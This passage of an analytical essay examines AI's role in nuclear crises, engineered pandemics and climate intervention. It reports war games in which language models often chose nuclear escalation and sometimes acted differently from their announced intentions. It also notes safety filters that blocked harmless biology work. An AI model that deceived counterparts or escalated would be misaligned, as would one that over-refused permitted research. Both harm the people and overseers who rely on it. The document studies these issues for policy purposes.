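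Better tracking of an opponent's nuclear weapons strengthens the incentive to strike first. Suppose a leader expects damage D if the opponent attacks with its whole arsenal. Striking first would destroy a share s of that arsenal and so cut the damage to (1 − s)D. If the leader believes the opponent will attack with probability q, and that there will otherwise be peace, the expected damage from waiting is qD. Striking first leads to less expected damage only when q is greater than 1 − s. Better tracking raises s, which lowers this threshold.

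When nobody can find the hidden weapons, s is close to zero and a first strike makes sense only if an attack is practically certain. If tracking raises s to 50%, a leader who thinks an attack is more likely than not has a reason to strike first. At 90%, believing there is a one-in-ten chance of attack is enough. The opponent can make the same calculation, and each side has more reason to expect an attack because it knows the other's threshold is lower.

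The formula overstates the temptation to strike first, however, because the damage from retaliation does not fall in proportion to the number of surviving warheads. A strike that destroyed 90% of a 300-warhead arsenal would leave 30, enough to ruin dozens of cities. Most leaders would be tempted to strike first only if they expected to destroy almost every warhead.

Locating all of a country's missile submarines or mobile launchers at once is hard. If a searcher has a 90% chance of locating each of four submarines, and the chances are independent, it will know where all four are about 66% of the time. With the same odds against 50 mobile launchers, it will locate them all about 0.5% of the time. Even a 99% chance per launcher raises that only to about 61%, and the attacker must still hit every launcher before it moves. These figures depend heavily on the chances being independent. One breakthrough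 that exposed every submarine at once would remove most of the protection that comes from having several.

Maas and colleagues also cite specialists who see "enduring obstacles" to training AI to recognize targets such as mobile launchers, because reliable images are scarce. Defenders can respond with decoys, better concealment and less predictable movements, and can use AI to plan these measures. Shaw and colleagues list more resilient deterrence among the opportunities that new technology brings.

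Recent events give some support to both sides. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from civilian trucks against five Russian air bases, one of them 2,700 miles from the Ukrainian border, and reportedly hit bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons had attacked part of the world's largest nuclear deterrent. But parked aircraft are far easier to find than submarines, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

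Fear of submarine tracking might cause harm even if the tracking never works. A government cannot measure how well its opponent can track its submarines, and the opponent has reasons both to hide a success and to claim one it has not had. Leaders therefore base their calculation on the value of s they fear rather than the true value. Maas and colleagues add that surveillance drones loitering near nuclear forces could look like scouts for a first strike even if their owner only wanted to monitor those forces.

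In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Analysts gave it mainly data that fitted their belief in American aggression, so its output confirmed that belief. Schwartz and Horowitz, relying on a 1990 report by an American intelligence advisory board, say that this bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. This effect did not depend on VRYAN locating any missiles. It is uncertain how much the program contributed, because Soviet leaders already feared an attack.

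### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers cannot observe how AI systems would behave in a real nuclear crisis, so they have tested language models in war games. In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each run a set of imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a war game about a crisis between the United States and China with more than 100 national security experts, and with language models standing in for them. The models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. They also did not show the differences in behaviour one would expect from players with different characters.

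Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London reports a larger test of newer ones. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

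On every turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program described these options in words without ranking them. Nuclear moves carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side that had chosen it.

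At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In 16 games, a model threatened strategic strikes, meaning attacks on the enemy's homeland. In the one game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played against itself for the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins over rivals, no deadline | Wins over rivals, with deadline |
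|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear move, which the accident rule raised to the top of the scale. Some of Payne's footnotes wrongly say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war.

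The other side backed off after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves, which ranged from alerts and warnings upwards. Across about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest move was to return to the starting position.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it was restrained, usually did what it said it would, and lost every game against a rival. When it faced defeat by a fixed turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight games and won six. If deadlines had made no difference, the chance of all six of its wins falling in those eight games would have been about 3%. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but Payne examined many patterns in a small set of games, and concedes that the effect of the deadlines cannot be fully separated from that of the particular scenarios they came with.

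### What such games reveal about advice

Payne's rules favoured escalation. The side that took the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the difference in violence, and a big enough lead ended the game. The models were given the results of earlier turns, so they could have learned that violence gained territory. A side that made a concession lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that chose it alone could win.

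The prompts also encouraged boldness. They described one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and one scenario told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that the models swapped sides and still behaved very differently from one another under the same instructions. That is a good defence of the comparisons between models, but not of the headline figure of 20 games in 21, which may result as much from the rules as from the models' choices. There is also no human result from the same game to compare it with. People in the 2023 cyber war games used nuclear weapons much less often, but the game was different.

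Playing a leader is also different from advising one. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine, and that the real dangers are arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but they could plausibly be used for advice. Futurism, a technology news site, quotes a specialist who has heard American commanders say they want someone to bring them the results of war games in a crisis. Automation bias could then lead commanders to give a model's recommendation more weight than it deserves.

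The result most relevant to an adviser's role concerns forecasting. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without following through, which Claude read as weakening resolve. Claude expected a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened strategic strikes and won. In two other games, Gemini noted GPT-5.2's habit of restraint just before a nuclear attack that Gemini had not predicted. An adviser whose forecasts had been right for many turns would have looked most trustworthy just before its forecast failed.

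This failure does not depend on the exact scoring, since any opponent can change its behaviour when time runs out. Anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have concluded that it was cautious. Payne recommends testing models under different time limits. Newer versions have since replaced the three models that played in the tournament, as Payne expected they soon would.

None of these experiments measured whether a model's advice changes what a person decides. A better test would give some teams of experienced officials an AI adviser and others none, in the same crisis with the same rules, and compare how far they escalate. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but its models replaced the human players instead of advising them.

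### Too much information and too little feeling

Accurate advice can still lead to a terrible decision. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that today's AI systems could contribute to nuclear war by overwhelming leaders with information and aggravating known weaknesses in human judgement. Of these weaknesses, they are most concerned about psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims, so a million deaths may trouble them little more than a hundred thousand.

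A survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults supports this. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran and could choose a nuclear strike on a major city, which would end the war sooner and without further American troop deaths. Among those who read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war. Support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6%, among those who read that it would kill 2 million.

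Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, so the comparison did make people respond to the number of deaths. But support for some kind of nuclear strike rose to 40%, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. If a programmer writing software to prepare a president's options added an extreme option for completeness, with an accurate casualty estimate, a smaller nuclear strike might become more likely. Slovic and Lin worry similarly about a Pentagon review that aims to give the president more nuclear options in a crisis.

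The experiment supports the paper's claim about numbing better than its claim about AI. It involved no AI system, and the participants were members of the public who could answer calmly and without a time limit. Extending the result to an overloaded president is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system correctly detects that an opponent's mobile launchers are moving, and a worried official thinks the opponent may be preparing to attack. A state that feared a first strike would also move its launchers to protect them, and better detection would show the movement sooner without revealing the motive.

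In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) does not object to AI in nuclear forces as such, and accepts that it could make predictive maintenance and operational planning more efficient. Slovic and Lin want institutional safeguards to protect leaders from their own worst impulses when they make decisions under stress, because more accurate information would not protect them.

### Automating retaliation

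A few strategists draw nearly the opposite conclusion and would take the decision to retaliate away from leaders. The Soviet Union set a precedent during the Cold War when it built a system known as Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker.

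Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States may need an AI-based system to guarantee nuclear retaliation. They reason that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to respond, so an enemy might hope to destroy the American command system before anyone could order a response. Guaranteed retaliation would remove that hope, and it could also calm a crisis by making it safer for a president to wait out an uncertain warning.

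In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry about a more aggressive use, which is to make a threat to start a nuclear war more believable. Such a threat is hard to believe when the other country can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared these contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a machine would be similar, because a computer would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences unless somebody programmed it to take them into account.

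In one experiment, British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. The threat was vague, explicitly nuclear with launch under human control, or explicitly nuclear with an automated launch system. Participants found both explicit threats more credible than the vague one and were more willing to give in to them.

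The added effect of automation was less clear. The 2025 version of the study describes the evidence as "somewhat inconsistent" across its three samples and limits the advantage to certain circumstances. The 2026 article drops these qualifications and says that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back down. The earlier wording is safer to rely on. Automation also had drawbacks for the side making the threat because, compared with the vague threat, it made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament.

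Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated nuclear launch systems, and the case against them is strong. Like AI for early warning, they would lack data from real attacks. Hackers might set one off or disable it. Computers can also act faster than people can correct them, as in 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market. Unlike those losses, a nuclear launch could not be reversed.

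An automated threat gains credibility because its owner cannot easily call it off, but this also makes it hard to stop after a false alarm. Better engineering would not remove this central problem. In the experiment, members of the public thought automated threats were more likely to cause accidental nuclear use, while members of Parliament, who are closer to real decisions, saw no significant difference.

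Coercing an enemy with an automated system also depends on the enemy believing that the system exists and that nobody can switch it off. Participants in the experiment were told about the system, but a real government would have to take its enemy's word for it. If that government responded by automating its own forces, neither side would be able to back down. Guaranteeing retaliation after an attack is a more modest aim. A state can pursue it with well-hidden submarines, which leave time for a human decision, and even the Soviet Dead Hand system left the last step to a person.

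## Engineered pathogens and the response to a pandemic

Only states have nuclear weapons, and other states can threaten them with retaliation. A biological attack could come from a small group or a single person, and a pandemic can also start with a laboratory accident or an infected animal. AI may change who can cause an outbreak and how quickly others detect and contain one.

These two effects work against each other, and timing matters because infections multiply. If cases double every three days, officials who notice the outbreak nine days earlier have an eighth as many cases to deal with. If cases double every two days, they have less than a twentieth as many. Early detection therefore matters most against the pathogens that spread fastest.

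### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The fullest estimate of the danger comes from a survey summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The participants then answered again for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities.

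The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers.

The survey also asked about a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. The median expert put the risk in that world at 1.25%, or 0.4% if governments and AI companies adopted two kinds of safeguard. Companies would keep their most advanced models private and protect them against jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. Major economies would require firms that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. By this estimate, the safeguards would remove nearly nine-tenths of the risk added by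 AI.

The forecast rose slightly more for a good score on a written test (1.5%) than for half of non-experts being able to make a virus (1.25%), which is odd because the second capability is much closer to an actual attack. The difference is probably too small to mean much, which is a reason to read all these figures as rough magnitudes.

AI already had one of the capabilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the same survey, reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute then tested this with SecureBio, which evaluates the biological risks of AI, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. AI probably also had a second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

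The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because people who expected the milestone after 2030 may have pictured a world in which AI had also advanced in many other ways. The institute later surveyed a second panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. By then o3 had passed the test, but the median forecast was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The second panel evidently did not think the test result had raised the risk fivefold.

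The reassuring figure of 0.4% doesn't describe the present either, because some developers let anyone download their models and the United States has no general law requiring DNA companies to screen orders. Panjabi (2026) writes in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening has not advanced since January.

### The laboratory trial

Answering questions about an experiment is easier than making one work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI gives beginners uplift, meaning laboratory ability they would not have had without it. Their non-profit, Active Site, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other had the internet and the leading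 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally stop dangerous biology questions.

Both groups spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that stood in for producing a virus, with no instruction beyond safety training. Four of the 77 people with AI (5%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (7%). The second panel had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists overestimated the most, at 40% and 30%, while superforecasters came closest, at 16% and 8%.

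So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled a beginner's odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Other measures suggest modest help. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6. That range makes a tenfold effect very unlikely for beginners like these using the AI models in the trial.

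The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and set the tasks separately. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, the AI group came to think AI was less helpful, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

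*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that bad advice was part of the reason for the result. Many readers had taken the result as proof that hands-on skill was the barrier. In one task, 56 people in the AI group had seemed to choose suitable materials, but only 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that just 29 had been following a plan that could have worked. Of those, 41% succeeded, so the practical work may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed. The 29 may also have been the more capable participants, in which case 41% is too high for everybody else. Models from 2026 no longer made the mistakes the paper identified.

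The trial lowered the second panel's forecasts only slightly. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The table compares their answers with those of the first panel.

| Panel | Assumption | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| First, experts only | None | 0.3% |
| First, experts only | AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
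| First, experts only | AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| First, experts only | The same, with safeguards on models and DNA orders | 0.4% |
| Second | None, before the trial's results | 0.3% |
| Second | None, after the trial's results | 0.2% |
| Second | A new trial finds 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| Second | A new trial finds 50% succeed | 1.3% |

A fivefold gain in the laboratory would thus raise the forecast risk only from 0.3% to 0.7%. If beginners using AI account for a share f of the 0.3% and nothing else changes, making them five times as successful multiplies the total risk by 1 + 4f. The total reaches 0.7% when f is about one-third. The other two-thirds would come from trained scientists, states and accidents, which the trial did not examine. The forecasters gave no such breakdown, but it shows why a null result with beginners can't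 settle the whole question.

### What newer models can do

AI helps beginners far more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people without a biology background on written, coding and analysis tasks, and they were about four times as accurate with AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites this result and reports a much larger trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In that trial, 527 teams played attackers and 67 specialists judged their work blind. The uplift stayed below the trial's threshold for concern overall, and biology was the least worrying of the four.

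Developers reach more cautious conclusions about their own products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. Anthropic also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model still could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Three weeks later, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same rating in that model's *System Card* (2026).

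This is consistent with the laboratory trial. The models are more than a year apart, and "meaningfully help" could describe a gain well within the trial's margin of error. A company deciding whether to add safeguards before a release also has good reason to assume the worse case.

Independent testers have seen no sudden jump in biology capabilities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's newest model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The model scored roughly three points higher than its predecessor but did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests. When a model already scores nearly three times as high as experts, a few more points reveal little about what a beginner could do with it.

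A new laboratory trial would be more informative. The second panel, surveyed before the notebook analysis appeared, expected 7% of people with AI to succeed if the earlier trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The AI developer Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Its first study, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared how well its own model and a rival, Kimi K3, helped beginners write a plan. The study was small, covered one pathogen and produced no statistically significant result.

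Automation could reduce the need for practical skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People had built and stocked the laboratory, and had to step in when machines failed. The published demonstrations did not involve live cells or animals, and did not test whether a beginner could do dangerous work there.

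Specialists' views range from alarm to dismissal. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that nightmare scenarios have taken over policy on unconventional weapons. Kaelber (2026), a researcher who uses AI in bioengineering, takes a middle position in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks and can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but in Kaelber's view they can't invent wholly new ones or replace the supplies that the work requires. He therefore expects the threat to resemble familiar ones and thinks defence should centre on the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses.

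Kaelber adds that the most important tools are specialised design programs, not chatbots, so stronger safeguards on chatbots would probably do little to prevent biological threats. If he is right, the first panel's estimate of 0.4% is too optimistic, because the panel assumed AI safeguards on chatbots and similar models.

### Detecting an outbreak

A pathogen designed on a computer has to be physically made before it can harm anybody, and each step gives defenders another chance to intervene. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an article on the website of the vaccine alliance Gavi, follows these steps from the AI model to the public health service. If prevention fails, the first job is to notice that people are falling ill with something unusual.

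AI can search genetic data from patients and sewage faster than analysts can. Some surveillance programmes, including one at the UK Health Security Agency, now read all the genetic material in a sample. Scientists don't need to know in advance which pathogen they are looking for, so this method is particularly useful against a pathogen nobody has seen before.

Disease monitoring needs people to collect samples, run sequencing machines and visit patients, both during and between outbreaks, because software can only analyse samples that someone has taken. *Deterrence by Resilience* (August 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes legal standards for how much of the United States this monitoring must cover and how fast it must work. It also proposes a dedicated fund that would pay for the monitoring and release emergency money automatically.

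Relying on an automated signal has misled people before. In the winter of 2012–13, a Google service that used web searches to track seasonal illness estimated about twice as many doctor visits as American health officials recorded. The officials could see the error because they still collected reports from clinics. If they had closed that system to save money, the error might have gone unnoticed. Fabricated reports of illness could cause a similar problem today by sending the few available investigators to the wrong places.

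### Finding where it came from

Attribution means establishing whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and who was responsible. AI can compare a pathogen's genome with thousands of others and look for traces of engineering. The Belfer Center wants to turn an American intelligence research programme on such traces into a permanent service with a reference library of different laboratories' signatures. RAND's *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* lists better surveillance and attribution among its seven priorities.

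The main limits here are political. Investigators need early samples and access to the place where the outbreak began, and a government with something to hide can refuse both. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for a 1979 outbreak in Sverdlovsk that killed more than 60 people. President Boris Yeltsin finally acknowledged in 1992 that military work had caused it.

Alarms from attribution software, like missile alarms, are easy to misread because real attacks are rare. If 1 in 200 unusual outbreaks were deliberate, and a program flagged 95% of those but also 5% of the rest, only about 9% of the flagged outbreaks would be deliberate. Even a correct finding that somebody engineered a pathogen would not identify the culprit or prove that the release was intentional.

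### Making a vaccine or treatment

Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. If AI had made the design instantly, the vaccine would have arrived only a few days sooner, because trials and manufacturing took up most of the year.

AI might save more time by improving the designs. Designing proteins that attach to a chosen target is a common step in drug development, and Kaelber estimates that the share of these designs that worked rose from about 1 in 1,000 in 2022 to half in 2025. Developers who start with better candidates spend less time on ones that fail. They still have to follow enough people for long enough to see whether a drug works and whether it causes harm.

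The Belfer Center's proposals focus on this bottleneck. Major hospitals would keep trial staff and contracts ready, and a national authority would start emergency trials. Companies would commit factories and computing power in advance, much as American airlines commit aircraft to the military for emergencies. The report also raises concerns about China's growing hold on drug ingredients and manufacturing, since a country could have an excellent AI-designed treatment and be unable to produce it.

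If a research team can no longer work without one company's AI model, an outage or a new restriction on the topics it can be used for would delay the team's work on a treatment.

### Distribution and public trust

AI can help predict where vaccine doses will be needed and plan their delivery, but nurses still have to give the injections and people have to accept them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how recommendation algorithms can spread misinformation that leads people to refuse vaccines.

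A small loss of trust in a vaccine can decide whether an outbreak shrinks or grows. Suppose each infected person would pass a disease to three others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine blocks 90% of infections. If 80% of people accept it, 72% of the population is protected, each case leads to about 0.84 new ones, and the outbreak dies away. If 70% accept it, each case leads to about 1.1 new ones and the outbreak keeps growing. Misinformation that dissuaded one person in ten would cancel much of the benefit of developing a vaccine faster.

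It is uncertain whether AI-made misinformation would have that much effect, since people refused vaccines long before chatbots existed. AI could also answer people's questions patiently and in their own languages. But if millions rely on the same few chatbots, one wrong answer about a new disease could reach all of them before doctors know enough to correct it.

### When safeguards block defenders

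The knowledge that helps an attacker often helps a vaccine researcher too, so a safeguard against one can hinder the other. There is good evidence that AI safeguards stop harmless work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the filters cautiously and admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average across all subjects. Two months later, the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these mistakes, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

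Virology stayed off limits, although virologists are among the people who would most need help in a pandemic. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research can apply to be vetted for the version with looser safeguards. This should work for a large institute that applies before an outbreak, but less well for a small hospital that finds the first cases and has never applied. If cases double every three days, they grow about 25-fold during a two-week check. No published study has measured how much defensive research the filters delay, so the concern about delay rests on argument.

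Restrictions on data raise the same problem. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports on a RAND study with nine measures, including tighter control of biological data and design tools that anybody can now download. The study's lead author, Steph Guerra, would give legitimate scientists tiered access, with the strictest checks on the data easiest to misuse. Guerra also thinks most of the dangerous thresholds still lie ahead, which leaves time to set up such a system before researchers need it urgently.

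### Several outbreaks at once

A response that copes with one outbreak may fail against several. Suppose a country faces five outbreaks and has a 90% chance of containing each one if each has its own staff and supplies. It will contain all five about 59% of the time. If the outbreaks have to share the same laboratories, nurses and trial sites, and the chance for each drops to 70%, the country will contain all five only about 17% of the time. The extra failures come from the interaction between outbreaks, since they would not happen if each outbreak occurred alone.

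AI might make simultaneous outbreaks more likely if it let one group do the work of several, or let several unconnected groups succeed in the same year. There is no direct evidence for this, since nobody has carried out such an attack. The belief that defences are weak has wider support. The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports from a workshop that many experts see the United States as more vulnerable to biological threats than ever (CGSR, 2026).

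Preparing for simultaneous outbreaks means keeping separate spare capacity for each, which is expensive because most of it stands idle in a normal year. AI systems can be copied quickly to handle more analysis, but hospitals and trained nurses cannot be added as quickly.

### An outbreak mistaken for an attack

Suppose soldiers on one side of a military stand-off fall ill with an unfamiliar disease. The outbreak may be natural, but their government already expects an attack. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) explains that the effects of biological weapons can be delayed or ambiguous, that states can hide weapons work inside legitimate science, and that attribution is often difficult. These features also make it hard for an innocent government to prove that it wasn't responsible.

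AI could make the mistake more likely. As it enables more people to engineer a pathogen, suspecting an attack becomes more reasonable. Forged documents or recordings could point to a culprit. Attribution software might classify an outbreak as deliberate, and leaders might treat its rating as proof. If they retaliated, the result would be inadvertent escalation.

There is some evidence that governments make such accusations wrongly. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons for use in South-East Asia, partly because of yellow spots found on leaves. Scientists later found that such spots were largely bee droppings. The accusation damaged relations but did not lead to war, and it concerned a supposed toxin rather than a spreading disease. The idea that a misread outbreak could lead to armed conflict is still speculative, and AI's part in it is even more so.

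An infection develops over days or weeks, so leaders have more time to decide than the half hour a missile warning allows. But they lack a trusted outsider to settle the question, because the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, has no inspectors. Sharing samples and investigating jointly would help, but two governments in a crisis may not agree to do either unless they have arranged it beforehand.

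### Deterrence by resilience

The Belfer Center argues that the usual forms of deterrence are no longer enough against biological attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, which requires a known culprit with something to lose. Deterrence by denial tries to convince attackers that they will fail. The center adds deterrence by resilience, which combines prevention, detection, attribution, readiness, response and recovery in one system, so that adversaries doubt whether an attack would succeed, spread or gain them anything.

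The new term overlaps heavily with the old one, since an attack that does not spread has been denied its effect. It is useful because it includes hospital trials, sewage monitoring and drug factories in national security. The RAND study that Owens describes likewise treats public health preparedness as a deterrent.

Resilience should deter a state that wants a military advantage, because an attack would carry a large risk for little gain. It may not deter someone who wants to kill at random or expects to die. But measures such as vaccine factories are useful even if they deter nobody, because they also work against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, which cannot be deterred.

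Resilience is also expensive and takes years to build. The report recommends measures ranging from new federal offices to industrial policy for drug makers, and says they should be treated as a whole. A government that can afford only part of the programme would do best to start with measures needed in every kind of outbreak, such as monitoring and the capacity to run trials.

### Triggers agreed in advance

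Raj Panjabi, who led biosecurity work at the White House, addresses the timing problem with a case from 2023, when his team learned that a virus from animals had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi said no, because the team had agreed beforehand to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of a real emergency. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases, so the team did not escalate the alert.

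He wants the same discipline for AI. In October 2026 President Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, but it mostly leaves the companies to decide when a risk has become serious enough to act. Panjabi proposes three triggers, each paired with an action:

- Somebody without advanced training uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require an expert. Independent evaluators should test models for this before release.
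- Somebody orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory. Design tools should carry watermarks so that investigators can trace their output.
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. Screening should expand at DNA suppliers, at laboratories that take remote orders, and for machines that make DNA on site.

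Participants in a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* also favoured "if–then" thresholds based on specific, measurable signs. In the forecasting study, experts had linked a fivefold rise in risk to AI matching top virologists on a test. AI did so years ahead of most forecasts, and without such thresholds there was no rule for how to respond.

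Panjabi's triggers are less precise than the one he used in 2023. Officials could compare emergency-room visits with those of earlier years, but they have no such measure for "substantially". The first trigger may already have been met, depending on how one reads Anthropic's judgement that its model could help a person with basic training. A numerical threshold would make the triggers more precise. For instance, a government could decide to act if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without, the result that more than doubled the second panel's forecast.

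The paired actions also take much longer than briefing a president. Legislators have to pass a screening law and suppliers have to install the systems, which could take years. If that work begins only when the trigger is met, the safeguard will not be ready until after the capability it was meant to contain has emerged. Independent testing, tracing tools and wider screening would have to be in place beforehand, and the trigger would be used to tighten them.

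## AI in decisions about cooling the climate

Solar radiation modification (SRM) covers proposed methods of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The most studied method would use high-flying aircraft to spread tiny reflective particles in the stratosphere, imitating the cooling effect of large volcanic eruptions. Reflecting about 1% of incoming sunlight would be enough to return the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level, according to *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026). But the greenhouse gases would stay in the air, so SRM would only mask the warming they cause, and a programme might have to run for decades. If a large programme stopped suddenly, much of that warming would return within years, which could cause a disaster of its own. Researchers call this termination shock.

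Nobody has yet used SRM to cool the planet, and Kushnir notes in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) that the world has not decided whether to. Interest is growing quickly. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a three-day summit in Reykjavik in October that drew more than 250 people, only a few years after hundreds of researchers called for an end to public funding of such work. The field is also attracting private money. In *Weather sovereignty* (2026), Kelkar sees the US and Chinese governments starting to treat the subject as a national security issue. Kushnir, Waxman and their co-authors work for Stardust, an Israeli company developing an SRM system, and so have a commercial interest in the rules they propose.

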